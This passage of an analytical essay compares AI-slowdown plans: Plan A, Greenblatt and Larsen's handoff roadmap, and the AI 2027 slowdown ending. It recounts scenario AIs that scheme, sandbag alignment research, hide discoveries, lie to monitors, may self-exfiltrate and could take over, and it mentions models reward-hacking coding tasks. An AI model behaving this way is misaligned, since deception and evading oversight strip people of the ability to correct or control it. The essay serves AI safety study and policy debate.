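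He considers the next stage ordinary science. Developers change the training, observe how the AIs change, and try again. They also use interpretability, which means studying a model's internal workings to understand its reasoning. Some of the improvements would be mundane. Companies today sometimes train models on coding problems that have no honest solution, so a model can earn its reward only by cheating. Companies try to remove such problems, but cleaning up the data isn't their highest priority while they are racing. Under Plan A they would have time to do it properly. They could also redesign their AIs to rely more on written reasoning.

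Kokotajlo thinks that with a couple of years and a huge investment, this could produce AIs that have a concept of honesty much like ours and act on it. Researchers would be able to write textbooks on how the training taught the AIs this concept and made them follow it.

He calls such AIs "non-robustly virtuous". They would be honest as far as anyone could tell, but nobody could prove that they would stay honest in strange situations that researchers couldn't test. Nobody could be sure that new AIs they designed would be honest, either. Still, they would be top experts sincerely trying to help, and there would be a great many of them.

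In the third stage, these AIs work on the harder problem of making alignment reliable. They might invent new mathematics for proving how an AI will behave, or new designs that people can understand from the ground up. The resulting AI may be only partly a neural network, or not one at all. If even this doesn't yield a complete proof, Kokotajlo imagines a chain of trust, in which people trust one AI deeply enough, and have given it enough time and resources, to let it design the next. This would be a handoff, the point at which AIs rather than humans take charge of developing their successors and keeping them safe.

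Critics at MIRI most doubt the step from the first stage to the second. According to Kokotajlo, they expect the people in charge to approve AIs that only seem aligned, so the army of sincere experts never exists. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, thinks humans and AIs working on alignment together would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen.

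This objection matters because all the later stages depend on the second. Billions of researchers are no help if they are good at producing work that only looks right. Kokotajlo answers that developers will have years to experiment and to look inside their models. But he also says that a smart, misaligned AI might hide its failings until it no longer needed to, and ordinary trial and error may not reveal that kind of failure.

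The final stage is the least developed. Plan A needs AIs that are good at philosophy as well as science, since people will eventually ask them to help settle questions such as what counts as suffering. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one author agreed that this may be very difficult and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The scenario's alignment roadmap discusses the handoff, but the team wrote it for Plan C, in which the United States slows down only as much as it can without losing its lead over China. For Plan A, the author mainly hoped that many people would make progress if they had access to roughly human-level AIs for many years.

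### When the hold would end

The hold has no fixed end, and the plan doesn't require governments to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo would extend the hold if alignment were going badly, if people found the changes too chaotic, or if the deal looked stable enough to last. He would shorten it if several independent lines of evidence showed that the AIs were aligned and the next administration had already said it wouldn't continue the pause.

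The 2040 date is therefore not a forecast of when researchers will solve alignment. Kokotajlo recalls that the team modelled the best length for the whole slowdown and got an answer close to ten years, which was also a convenient round number.

Alexander separates two decisions. The first is to give AIs the final say over the most dangerous actions, such as launching nuclear weapons, once people are very certain that the AIs are aligned. Human governments still decide ordinary policy. The second is to allow the AIs to build superintelligence, which requires stronger evidence because a method that works for top-expert AIs may not work for something far smarter. In the story the second decision comes soon after the first, but Alexander says that is "just for narrative flow". He would give the AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure.

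However, an indefinite hold would face the same difficulty as Plan S, because the deal behind it might not last for decades either. Permission to wait is most useful if alignment takes a few years longer than expected, and much less useful if it takes another half-century, unless people have first made AIs trustworthy enough to help keep the peace.

### The authors' odds

The authors put the chance of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%, estimates that Kokotajlo describes as quick guesses. He considers any major deal with China unlikely, but thinks the least likely part is probably the requirement that companies publish all their research. He would be very happy with a weaker version in which several independent auditors could check what companies were doing.

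Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also thinks Plan A isn't likely to happen. He supports it anyway because he believes even a partial or badly executed version would help, as long as it included inspections and very strong transparency. Soares doubts it would work as written, but sees some chance that attempting it would convince world leaders to shut down AI development.

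Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan, though he says estimates vary within the team. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Combined with the estimated chance of adoption, his figure implies only about a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe under it. Overall, he expects that people won't solve these problems in time.

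He recommends the plan because he thinks that, under current conditions, AIs would more likely than not turn on people. A 15% risk is a large improvement, but he doesn't regard it as acceptable in itself, and he says he would welcome a more cautious plan if governments could make it last.

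## Pausing when AI could take over safety research

If the United States and China never make a deal, a single company may still be willing to slow down, but only until a competitor catches up. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote an alignment roadmap for such a company as a supplement to *AI 2040*. They recommend that the company keep making its AI more capable until the AI could take over safety research, and then pause. They call the document "a very rough draft" and ask readers to treat it as internal research notes.

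### Five plans, from ten years to none

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, ordered by how much political will they require. Plan A is the most ambitious.

| Plan | Who makes the effort | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months |
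| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. For Plan D, which is roughly today's situation, his estimate was about 45%, according to *The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk. By these estimates, moving from Plan D to Plan A would remove more than four-fifths of the risk. The essay adds that Greenblatt now expects a smaller reduction.

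The roadmap is for Plan C but widens the possible lead to 1–12 months. The company's leaders are willing to slow down for several months, but lean towards continuing and would accept a large chance of AI takeover to improve their odds of winning. The same advice applies to the version of Plan C in which the US government does the slowing down.

Greenblatt and Larsen write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, which seems inconsistent with an estimate of 45% for the weaker Plan D. They still recommend it because a company with so little time may face an even greater danger from less careful competitors. In *AI 2027*, the leading company also uses its lead to slow down, and Kokotajlo called that ending a "terrifying path" in an interview with Rodriguez.

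### From preparation to handoff

The roadmap divides the company's work into four phases. The preparation phase has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up AI research labour more than threefold, or can do almost everything a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that until then AIs are too weak to be a major threat to humanity by themselves, and not yet useful enough to transform safety research.

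By the mitigation phase, the AIs may be scheming, which means secretly working towards their own goals while appearing to cooperate, and they are capable enough to do serious damage if nobody guards against it. They are also very useful, and the company uses them for safety research and to buy time, for example by developing better ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrating the dangers to governments. If this goes very well, Plan C may turn into Plan B or Plan A. General capabilities keep rising throughout the phase.

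By default, the pause starts when the AIs reach the minimum-handoff level. The company stops increasing their general capability and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy and better at safety work. It should pause for longer if it sees signs of scheming or if preparations take longer than expected, and for less time if competitors are close behind.

The pause ends with the handoff. The AIs then develop and align their successors, deal with threats from outside the company, and make strategic decisions. Greenblatt still wants people to have final authority over the AIs and to decide long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth. He and Larsen think responsibility could also pass to the AIs gradually, but that this would probably be riskier than a well-planned handoff.

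The company can't use its whole lead on the pause, because the AIs also need time after the handoff. They may have to stay ahead of competitors while keeping each new generation aligned. Or they might share a cheap alignment method with everyone, help governments regulate the other companies, or even sabotage those companies. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses, with a question mark after the figure, that a lead of about a month would give the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they were good enough to start with. A company that kept too little time in reserve might have to make its AIs more capable so that they could work faster, which would use up still more of its lead.

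A pause of a few months also leaves very little time for the work. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. The roadmap aims more modestly for the first AIs in charge to be aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors better in all these respects, even if they aren't perfectly aligned. Greenblatt calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but doesn't know how hard it would be to reach. Aguirre's fern analogy was aimed at this kind of chain of successors.

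Greenblatt's target for the handoff is AIs that match top human experts in safety research and judgement, and that actually apply these abilities to the problem. These experts disagree strongly about what to do, but he guesses that expert-level judgement would still be enough, partly because the AIs could run experiments that would settle many disagreements and could pursue several strategies at once.

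### The minimum-handoff level

Greenblatt and Larsen define the minimum-handoff level as the level of general capability that would be enough for a handoff to work if the AIs were also sufficiently aligned. The company may still have to improve particular skills, as long as this doesn't raise general capability. Once the company had finished preparing them, AIs at this level could at least automate AI research and continuing technical safety work.

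An AI can therefore reach the minimum-handoff level while scheming against its makers. The definition leaves out trustworthiness because the company needs the pause to make its AIs trustworthy. If the company waited to pause until its AIs were both capable and trustworthy, it might keep making untrustworthy AIs more capable and never pause.

The level of capability needed for the handoff also depends on what the AIs are bad at. Much safety research is conceptual, and AIs learn it less easily than coding because people find it hard to tell whether the results are right. If AIs lag far behind in conceptual research, they will already be extraordinarily fast at other AI research by the time they can take over safety work. Larsen is "pretty uncertain" how much AIs at the minimum level for handoff would speed up AI research, and his 80% range is 5 to 100 times. Greenblatt would train AIs specifically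 in conceptual research and good judgement, so that they can take over safety work sooner, with less general capability. Such training could also speed up AI development as a whole, so he and Larsen would pursue it only with care.

The minimum-handoff level is probably close in general intelligence to the level at which Plan A holds. Greenblatt would first hand off to AIs no smarter than top human experts, though they might think more than thirty times as fast. They wouldn't have to match the experts at everything, because their strengths could make up for their weaknesses. The main difference from Plan A is that the company has months instead of about ten years.

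The minimum-handoff level could be much higher if a handoff requires AIs that learn from very little data as well as human experts do. Such AIs could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so they would probably be superhuman in most fields, or could quickly become so. Greenblatt tentatively thinks a handoff doesn't require this ability, but says it is unclear.

### Why spend the lead late

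The case for pausing at this level starts from the limited time a company has to pause. A company that is six months ahead can pause for only six months in total before its nearest competitor overtakes it, though it may be able to extend its lead. An early pause could even gain back the time it used if it alarmed governments enough to make them restrain competitors.

A month of pause should also produce more safety research when the AIs are more capable. Greenblatt estimates that a superhuman coder would speed up AI research labour about fifteenfold. This is higher than the fivefold progress multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast*, which also accounts for the shortage of compute. Between the end of the preparation phase and the arrival of a superhuman coder, he expects safety research to go about three times as fast, on average, as without AI.

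One of his estimates raises the speedup of AI research to the power of 0.6 to get the speedup of safety research, so a 15-fold speedup in AI research gives about a 5-fold speedup in safety research. Safety research gains less because it is more confused and its results are harder to verify, though it probably benefits more from extra labour and depends less on compute. A later pause also lets researchers study more capable systems directly. These are reasonable grounds for thinking later months are worth more, but any figure for the difference is a guess.

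Scarcity and faster research alone would be reasons to keep waiting. The argument for stopping at the minimum-handoff level also assumes that the danger is fairly low before that level and rises more steeply after it. Greenblatt and Larsen rely on this assumption without stating it. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt does argue that handing off to more capable AIs is more dangerous. As in the case for Plan A, they are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. They could also do more harm if someone stole or misused them.

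These are good reasons to expect danger to increase with capability. They don't show that danger starts to increase faster at the level where a handoff becomes possible, or that developing AI up to that level is fairly safe. The assumption is least plausible if AIs are slow to learn conceptual research, because they would then be far beyond human ability in many other fields before the company paused.

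Greenblatt makes a stronger argument for handing off soon after the AIs could do the work. Once they can do everything the job requires, they will probably manage the situation better than people, because they are so much faster. They can also put what would be years of human thought into deciding whether to build a smarter AI, so the company has less reason to build the smarter AI itself.

### The limit set by human understanding

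Smarter AIs might do more safety research during the pause. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this would help much, because people have to understand the research well enough to know it is correct. If the AIs worked faster than people could follow, the company would have to hold them back.

Greenblatt makes a similar argument about the period after the handoff. A more capable AI might do the work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times. But people will already have needed at least a few months to make the handoff safe, and the AI's extra speed doesn't shorten that time.

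Suppose people need three months to prepare, and the AIs then have to do a year's worth of human work. The AIs would need about 18 days at 20 times human speed, and less than a day at 500 times. The faster AIs would shorten the total from about 3.6 months to 3, which is a small gain for the extra risk.

The answer changes if much more work remains. Ten years' worth of work would take six months at 20 times human speed but only about a week at 500 times. A company with one month in reserve could finish only with the faster AI. Greenblatt replies that the first AIs in charge could themselves hand off to smarter ones once they judged it safe. He accepts that starting with a smarter AI might be better if the first ones could improve alignment only by a slow, inefficient process, but he considers this unlikely.

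The limit on human understanding also weakens the case for waiting as long as the roadmap recommends. People may struggle to keep up long before AI reaches the minimum-handoff level. If they can follow safety research at only three times its normal pace, even a superhuman coder would produce more than they can use, and the company would gain little by saving its lead for later.

### A six-month lead

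In an illustrative example, a company has a six-month lead and reserves one month for after the handoff, so it can pause for five months. It could pause at the end of the preparation phase, at the minimum-handoff level, or later. The assumed speedups of AI research labour at these levels are 3, 40 and 150 times, respectively. The speedup of safety research is that number raised to the power of 0.6, the exponent Greenblatt uses. People can use the results at no more than ten times the normal pace.

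| When the company pauses | Speedup of AI research labour | Speedup of safety research | Usable research from five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3x | 1.9x | 10 months' worth |
| Minimum-handoff level | 40x | 9x | 46 months' worth |
| Later | 150x | 20x, but people can use only 10x | 50 months' worth |

Pausing at the minimum-handoff level produces almost five times as much research as pausing early. An early pause leaves the company with only its reserve month when it reaches the minimum-handoff level, so it has no time to study the AIs that will take over safety research. Waiting for the highest level adds just four months' worth of research, though it would add more than four years' worth if people could keep up with everything the AIs did.

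The company could also divide its lead between the early point and the minimum-handoff level. It would lose about seven months' worth of research for each month it moved from the minimum-handoff level to the early point. That could be worthwhile if it had found a specific danger it needed to fix before continuing.

The advantage of waiting depends heavily on the assumptions. If AIs at the minimum-handoff level speed up research labour only fivefold, five months at that level produce 13 months' worth of research, not much more than the early pause does. If people can keep up with only three times the normal pace, the total is 15 months. The power of 0.6 may also be too high for the more capable AIs, since Greenblatt expects safety research to fall further behind once AI passes the superhuman coder level.

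The table also leaves out the danger of continuing without a pause. Suppose going from the early point to the minimum-handoff level adds five percentage points to the risk of a takeover. The three extra years' worth of research would then have to reduce the remaining risk by more than five points to make up for it. They might well, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

### When to pause earlier or go further

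Greenblatt and Larsen treat the minimum-handoff level as a default and give several reasons to depart from it. For example, a company with a very large lead could pause earlier and still have time for a second pause at the minimum-handoff level. They think such a lead is unlikely under Plan C.

Poor security could let American companies slow down early without losing much of their lead. If Chinese companies advance mainly by stealing American models and algorithms, they will have less to steal when the American companies slow down together, so they will slow down too. The American companies could then gain time by going only as fast as China would have gone anyway. They might never need to stop completely, or they might keep this pace until the minimum-handoff level and pause there.

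The decision is harder if the company might not be able to contain its AIs all the way to the minimum-handoff level. If it continues, the AIs could take over before the planned pause begins. It could instead stop when it is no longer sure that it could contain anything smarter. Greenblatt and Larsen would still accept some of this danger under Plan C, because an earlier pause would leave less time to make the handoff safe. They are judging the case of a company with months available, so governments with ten years have little reason to take the same risk.

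The company should consider going further if the AIs' ability limits the research more than human understanding does, and if it could contain smarter AIs and get useful work out of them. It would also have good reason to go further if it was confident that it had a method to prevent scheming at higher capability levels but still had other preparations to finish. Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect either situation, because they think human understanding will be the tighter limit and scheming will be the main obstacle to a safe handoff.

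Under Plan D, the safety team can't stop the company from training more capable AIs. The team may have to wait for those AIs before it can complete even basic preparations for a handoff.

A company might also go further to avoid a handoff altogether. It could use its AIs to develop computer emulations of human brains, so that human minds could work at AI speed without having to trust the AIs' judgement. The roadmap estimates, with very low confidence, that this might take three to five years after fairly powerful AIs arrive, even with an effort that could cost trillions of dollars. That makes the approach almost hopeless under Plan C.

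The company could instead stop and let its competitors overtake it. With no lead to protect, it could put all its resources into safety research and share the results with whichever company eventually handed safety research over to AI. Its sacrifice might also convince governments that it was seriously worried. Greenblatt and Larsen think that stopping may look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, but they expect chief executives to resist it strongly. The new leader might also fail to use the research properly, although Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a company could believe this mainly because it wanted to stay ahead.

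The same kind of self-interest could affect a decision to go beyond the minimum-handoff level. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt worries that companies will use safety as an excuse to keep making AI more capable, while putting off the handoff because it sounds more frightening. He therefore favours a strong default of handing off close to the minimum level, even though a smarter AI could have some advantages.

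He and Larsen expect real companies to act much less sensibly. They guess that companies will pass the minimum-handoff level without pausing, and that AIs will end up in charge because people can no longer follow what is happening. To prevent this, a company would have to notice when it was reaching the level, which may be difficult because the definition depends on what its AIs could do if they were aligned.

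## AI 2027: slowing down after a superhuman AI researcher

Unlike a company following Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap, OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, doesn't decide in advance even roughly where it will pause. It keeps making its AI more capable until October 2027, when its leaders have to decide whether to trust Agent-4, which is already better than any human at AI research and may be working against them.

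### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

The table follows OpenBrain's most capable AI through the slowdown ending. The racing and slowdown endings are identical until October 2027.

| Date | OpenBrain's leading AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10x |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 25x |
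| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher | 50x |
| October 2027 | Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4 | 20x, down from 70x |
| January 2028 | Safer-2 | Similar to Agent-4 in October |
| February 2028 | Safer-3 | 200x |
| April 2028 | Safer-4, a superintelligence | – |

The first warning comes in January 2027, when OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and wanted to survive, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and avoid detection. The company decides not to release Agent-2 to the public but uses thousands of copies to speed up its own research.

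Agent-3 arrives in March. It does much of its thinking in neuralese, so researchers can no longer check its reasoning by reading it. Over the following months it tells fewer lies in tests, but the safety team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain's general attitude is that its methods seem to work and that the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees.

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. As a result, Agent-4's goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoying constraint. It is supposed to design a successor, Agent-5, that follows those rules, but it secretly plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4.

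Agent-3, which still monitors the newer Agent-4, finds signs that Agent-4 is deliberately doing some alignment research badly. Tools that examine Agent-4's internals also detect activity related to deception and AI takeover when its work doesn't involve either. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and the tools often raise false alarms. Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity.

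### Two votes on the same evidence

In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's internal memo about its concerns to the *New York Times*. After a public backlash, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. As a compromise, the chief executive suggests more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

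In the racing ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes, which remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 finishes Agent-5 in November, and superintelligence follows in December. In 2030 the AIs take over, and humanity doesn't survive.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The members have the same evidence in both endings, which differ only because two of the ten change their minds. Public pressure helps persuade them, and it would have been much weaker without the leaked memo.

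The committee is unlikely to get a second chance. In the racing ending, Agent-5 understands what kind of evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure that none appears. It also produces convincing evidence that it deserves more trust. Agent-3 was often dishonest but wasn't plotting against the company, so there was no plot to discover. In this story, people can catch an AI scheming only during the roughly two months between when it starts to scheme and when it becomes good enough to hide it.

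### From Agent-4 to Safer-1

After the vote, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that its copies share, so they have to communicate through written messages in English. Weaker AIs can read all of these messages, and it is now much harder for Agent-4 to keep its story consistent. The alignment team collects the lies it finds and uses them to train a lie detector.

The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise as before. They question separate copies of Agent-4, saved in different weeks, about its earlier research, and the copies contradict one another. The researchers find that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has hidden its discoveries to use them to control Agent-5. This finally persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down. They restart older models, including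 Agent-3, to continue the work.

The first vote therefore required much less evidence than the shutdown did. The committee restricted Agent-4 on suspicion, and the restrictions helped the researchers find proof. A real company could do the same by deciding in advance that weak evidence is enough to restrict and investigate a system, even if stopping all use of it requires more.

OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which starts from the same basic training as Agent-2 and has no neuralese, so it has to reason in English. Other software rewords its reasoning to make it difficult to hide messages there. On large tasks, separate copies make the plan, explain it and carry it out. OpenBrain doesn't trust Agent-4 but uses it to help train Safer-1, its replacement, because people can't keep up with the research on their own and the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

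Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as Agent-4's did. But people can usually understand what it is thinking, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting. They can also see how it is misaligned, which they never could with Agent-4.

The alignment team trains many models, reads their reasoning to find out which goals they have actually learned, and uses the results to improve the next round of training. Hundreds more alignment researchers join the project, and by January 2028 they have Safer-2, an aligned model whose reasoning is readable and which is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October 2027.

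### How much OpenBrain slows down

OpenBrain has no AI as capable as October's Agent-4 for about three months. Its research slows from 70x to 20x the ordinary pace, which is still extremely fast. At 20x, the company makes more than three years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. With Agent-4, it would have made almost twelve years' worth.

Safer-1, the weaker system, is still fairly capable. Its multiplier puts it between the Agent-3 of June and the Agent-3 of August, and close to the 25x that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a superhuman AI researcher. In June, OpenBrain's multiplier was only 10x, and most of its human employees could already no longer contribute anything useful. OpenBrain has therefore gone back only a few months, to a level at which people were already struggling to follow their AIs' research.

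This speed explains how so much alignment work could fit into one winter. AIs do most of the thinking and all of the coding, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work alone. People still read the reports and argue about whether a model is safe, because they don't fully trust the AIs. The multiplier doesn't measure how much faster this human review would be.

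General capability keeps rising throughout OpenBrain's slowdown. Safer-3, which arrives in February 2028, is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Plan A would hold AI at about this level for years, but OpenBrain goes past it in two months. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the racing ending, where it arrives in December 2027.

The delay changes which AI becomes superintelligent, because OpenBrain uses the time to replace a line of AIs that were plotting against it with one it has some reason to trust. Four months would be enough to save everyone if the replacement worked, but the delay would make little difference if it only seemed to work.

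### Stopping on evidence

OpenBrain slows down because of evidence about one particular AI, Agent-4, not because its AI has reached a certain level of capability. That evidence could only be gathered once Agent-4 existed, and by the time the committee votes, Agent-4 is already running the company's cybersecurity and designing its own successor.

If OpenBrain had promised to pause once an AI might be able to survive and spread without human help, it would have had to pause at Agent-2, nine months before the vote. Agent-2 only tripled the pace of research, and AI 2027 describes it as mostly aligned.

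The kind of trigger also affects who has the burden of proof. If a company waits for evidence before stopping, people who want to stop have to show that the AI is dangerous, but if it stops at a set capability, people who want to continue have to show that going further is safe. This matters a great deal in October, when neither side can prove its case.

In one experiment, the safety team deliberately trained misaligned models and found that OpenBrain's methods couldn't reliably detect or correct their scheming. OpenBrain therefore might not know if Agent-4 were scheming, which would be a strong reason to stop under a rule that required proof of safety. But the committee can dismiss the result because it doesn't show that Agent-4 is scheming.

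Waiting for evidence has advantages. It keeps a company that has succeeded in aligning its AI from giving up its lead unnecessarily. Leaders may also be more willing to make sacrifices after a real incident than in response to a theoretical danger. The researchers in the story also learn a lot from Agent-4, whose hidden work on interpretability wouldn't have existed if OpenBrain had stopped earlier.

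These advantages depend on catching the AI in time and keeping it under control afterwards. The roadmap for Plan C uses evidence more safely. The company pauses at the minimum-handoff level even if it finds nothing wrong, and treats signs of scheming as a reason to pause for longer.

### Whether anyone would catch Agent-4

MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) gives Max Harms's personal view of the scenario. Harms admires it as a whole but thinks the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and that only the racing ending is realistic. Several of Harms's disagreements are about events that have to go well for the slowdown to succeed.

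The first of these is that OpenBrain notices something is wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, since it is somewhat superhuman at this kind of work. They are also unsure how hard the company would look for scheming, or how many of its staff would know how to. Harms expects plenty of warning signs, but thinks they will be ambiguous enough for people in power to learn to ignore them.

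Leaders would then have to take the problem seriously, and Harms doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would. They are used to leading people, so they would probably ask for better oversight rather than a fundamentally different kind of AI. Harms holds this view less firmly than some of the others, because leaders with an engineering background might have influence.

Agent-4 would also have to remain under OpenBrain's control while people decided what to do about it. Harms expects that it would have read *AI 2027* and would know that a committee might shut it down, so it would escape from the company's data centres in advance and prepare to retaliate if anyone tried to stop it.

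Kokotajlo and colleagues had considered whether Agent-4 would escape and thought it possible but not the most likely outcome. OpenBrain would probably notice eventually, and Agent-4 can expect more power if it stays and keeps the company's trust. A reply to Harms added that people would react far more harshly to an escaped AI than to one that had lied about its research. Agent-4 would also fall behind other AIs without OpenBrain's chips.

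This is a good explanation of why Agent-4 stays in September, but it is less convincing for October, when the leaked memo is in the newspapers and Agent-4 has much less trust left to protect. Agent-4 still runs the company's cybersecurity then, and the committee hasn't yet restricted it. An AI that had weighed the risks of escaping before the leak might well decide differently after it.

### Whether OpenBrain could repair it

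Luckily for the researchers, Agent-4's discoveries about interpretability are complicated but still understandable with effort. In the racing ending, Agent-4 uses the same line of research in November to rebuild itself as Agent-5. If the committee had waited another month, OpenBrain might have had to recover far more advanced work from a far more capable AI.

The rest of the repair depends on readable reasoning. OpenBrain has to be able to go back to AIs that think in English, and what those AIs write has to reflect what they think. Safer-1 also has to be capable enough to do the research without neuralese. AI 2027 assumes that all of this is possible and that it lowers OpenBrain's multiplier by about 50 points.

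Harms approves of keeping the AI's reasoning readable and of not training the AI to make its thoughts look good. The concern is that developers who then select strongly for AIs that seem safe may end up with one that fools them. If they train a hundred models and reject every one whose reasoning shows bad intentions, a model that passes may have good intentions, or it may have bad ones that don't show up in its reasoning. The more models they reject, the more likely they are to come across one of the second kind.

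OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to Safer-2 in roughly this way. It reduces the danger by using what it reads in the models' reasoning to improve the training method, rather than just picking the best-looking model, but it still relies on that same reasoning to check the result. In AI 2027, the method succeeds within about two months, which is probably the scenario's most important technical assumption.

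Safer-3 has a more advanced design that resembles Agent-4's, so people can no longer follow its reasoning and have to rely on Safer-2 to interpret it. They let Safer-3 design Safer-4 because the argument for its safety seems good enough.

By April 2028, AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for Safer-4's safety. The human researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and some beg for more time. OpenBrain slowed down when it faced much the same choice in October with a far less powerful AI, but this time it continues because DeepCent is close behind. In the story Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but nobody could have been sure of this in advance.

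### Whether a two-month lead is enough

OpenBrain starts with a two-month lead, then goes three months without an AI as good as the one it gave up. By December, DeepCent's AI is about as capable as OpenBrain's.

In November, the American government rescues OpenBrain. The president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to close down the AGI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. They sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. The companies' leaders cooperate in return for a role in the project. The United States also carries out cyberattacks on China. By February 2028, the attacks have slowed Chinese progress by 40%, counting the time DeepCent loses to its own security measures. OpenBrain then has a multiplier of 200x and DeepCent 150x.

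Even in the hopeful ending, the two-month lead isn't enough without the government taking over competitors' chips. A company that slowed down without this help would probably fall behind and stay there. Under Greenblatt's Plan C, for example, the leading company can't count on it. The other American companies in the story also trail OpenBrain by months, so one of them might have overtaken it if the government had done nothing.

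Harms also thinks the starting lead is too large, because the leading companies are so close together, and ideas spread between them so easily, that none is likely to be several months ahead. One of the scenario's authors replied that he now saw the race as closer than he had before, but still thought it reasonable to guess that in a few years one company would lead by a couple of months.

More generally, Harms expects that if either country went back to weaker models, the other would overtake it. If both paused, people who wanted faster progress would take the models to other countries and continue there. Only a worldwide moratorium seems likely to work, and that would be extremely hard to achieve. Harms's view is close to that of Scher and his colleagues, and it is an argument against slowing down alone at any level of capability.

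*LessDoom* (2025), a response published the day after *AI 2027*, criticises both of the scenario's endings for leaving out the main downside of an American slowdown, a much higher chance that Chinese companies win. It argues that anyone who takes a slowdown seriously should write out what would happen then. It also predicts that readers will ignore the scenario's disclaimers, because one ending leads to abundance and democracy and the other to everyone's death.

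The criticism is partly right. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead and China considers war, but the US government intervenes just in time, and no version of the story has China stay ahead. Even if China did, it might not end up in control, because DeepCent's AI is also misaligned and the company has even less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had in August. On the scenario's own assumptions, DeepCent's AI would probably take over from the Chinese government too.

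In the slowdown ending, people slow down before they have an international agreement. The US and Chinese governments discuss a deal in December 2027 but don't reach one, because neither believes it could verify the other's honesty. They sign a treaty only in July 2028, after their superintelligent AIs have negotiated it. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space, and DeepCent's misaligned AI gets the rest.

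### What the authors wanted instead

Kokotajlo and colleagues agree with much of this criticism. They warn that the slowdown ending isn't a recommendation, and they write that its success takes "a combination of luck, rude awakenings, pivots", a great deal of alignment work, and good people winning struggles for power. But they believe that many people, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are aiming for something similar, and they invited the companies to write down what they expect to happen.

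The slowdown in AI 2027 comes so late because the racing ending was written first. The hopeful ending had to start with the same misaligned AI, Agent-4, and the same concentration of power. It was an attempt to find the most likely way for people to remain in control from there. AI 2027 does not compare this starting point with earlier places to stop.

When a reader asked for an ending the team could recommend, a co-author replied that they had tried to write one. In that version, the leading American and Chinese projects both stop after finding evidence of severe misalignment. The two countries sign a treaty, negotiated by humans rather than AIs, to pause developing AI smarter than humans. Researchers then take one to twenty years to solve alignment, perhaps with AI help.

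That version would still have relied on evidence to stop the projects, but it would have removed the race that forces OpenBrain to hurry. The team dropped it because they struggled to make it feel realistic. In the AI Futures Project's later *AI 2040*, the two governments act before AI can automate its own research, so they don't first have to catch a misaligned AI like Agent-4.

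## Scenarios and critics that choose no stopping point

Most of the scenarios so far come from people who expect an intelligence explosion and have a view about where to stop before it. Other writers describe several possible futures without recommending any. In some of these, AI development slows down, usually because something goes wrong.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, present five scenarios in *The future of AI*, the online edition of their study. The scenarios differ in whether automated research makes AI improve rapidly and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build it. Each scenario has two endings.

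*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, also has five scenarios. The office left out UK government action so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario. This partly explains why nobody in the scenarios chooses to stop, though American or Chinese leaders still could have. A longer scenario, first published on a personal blog in early 2025, follows a single line of events to 2040.

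| Scenario | What slows AI development | AI at that point | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
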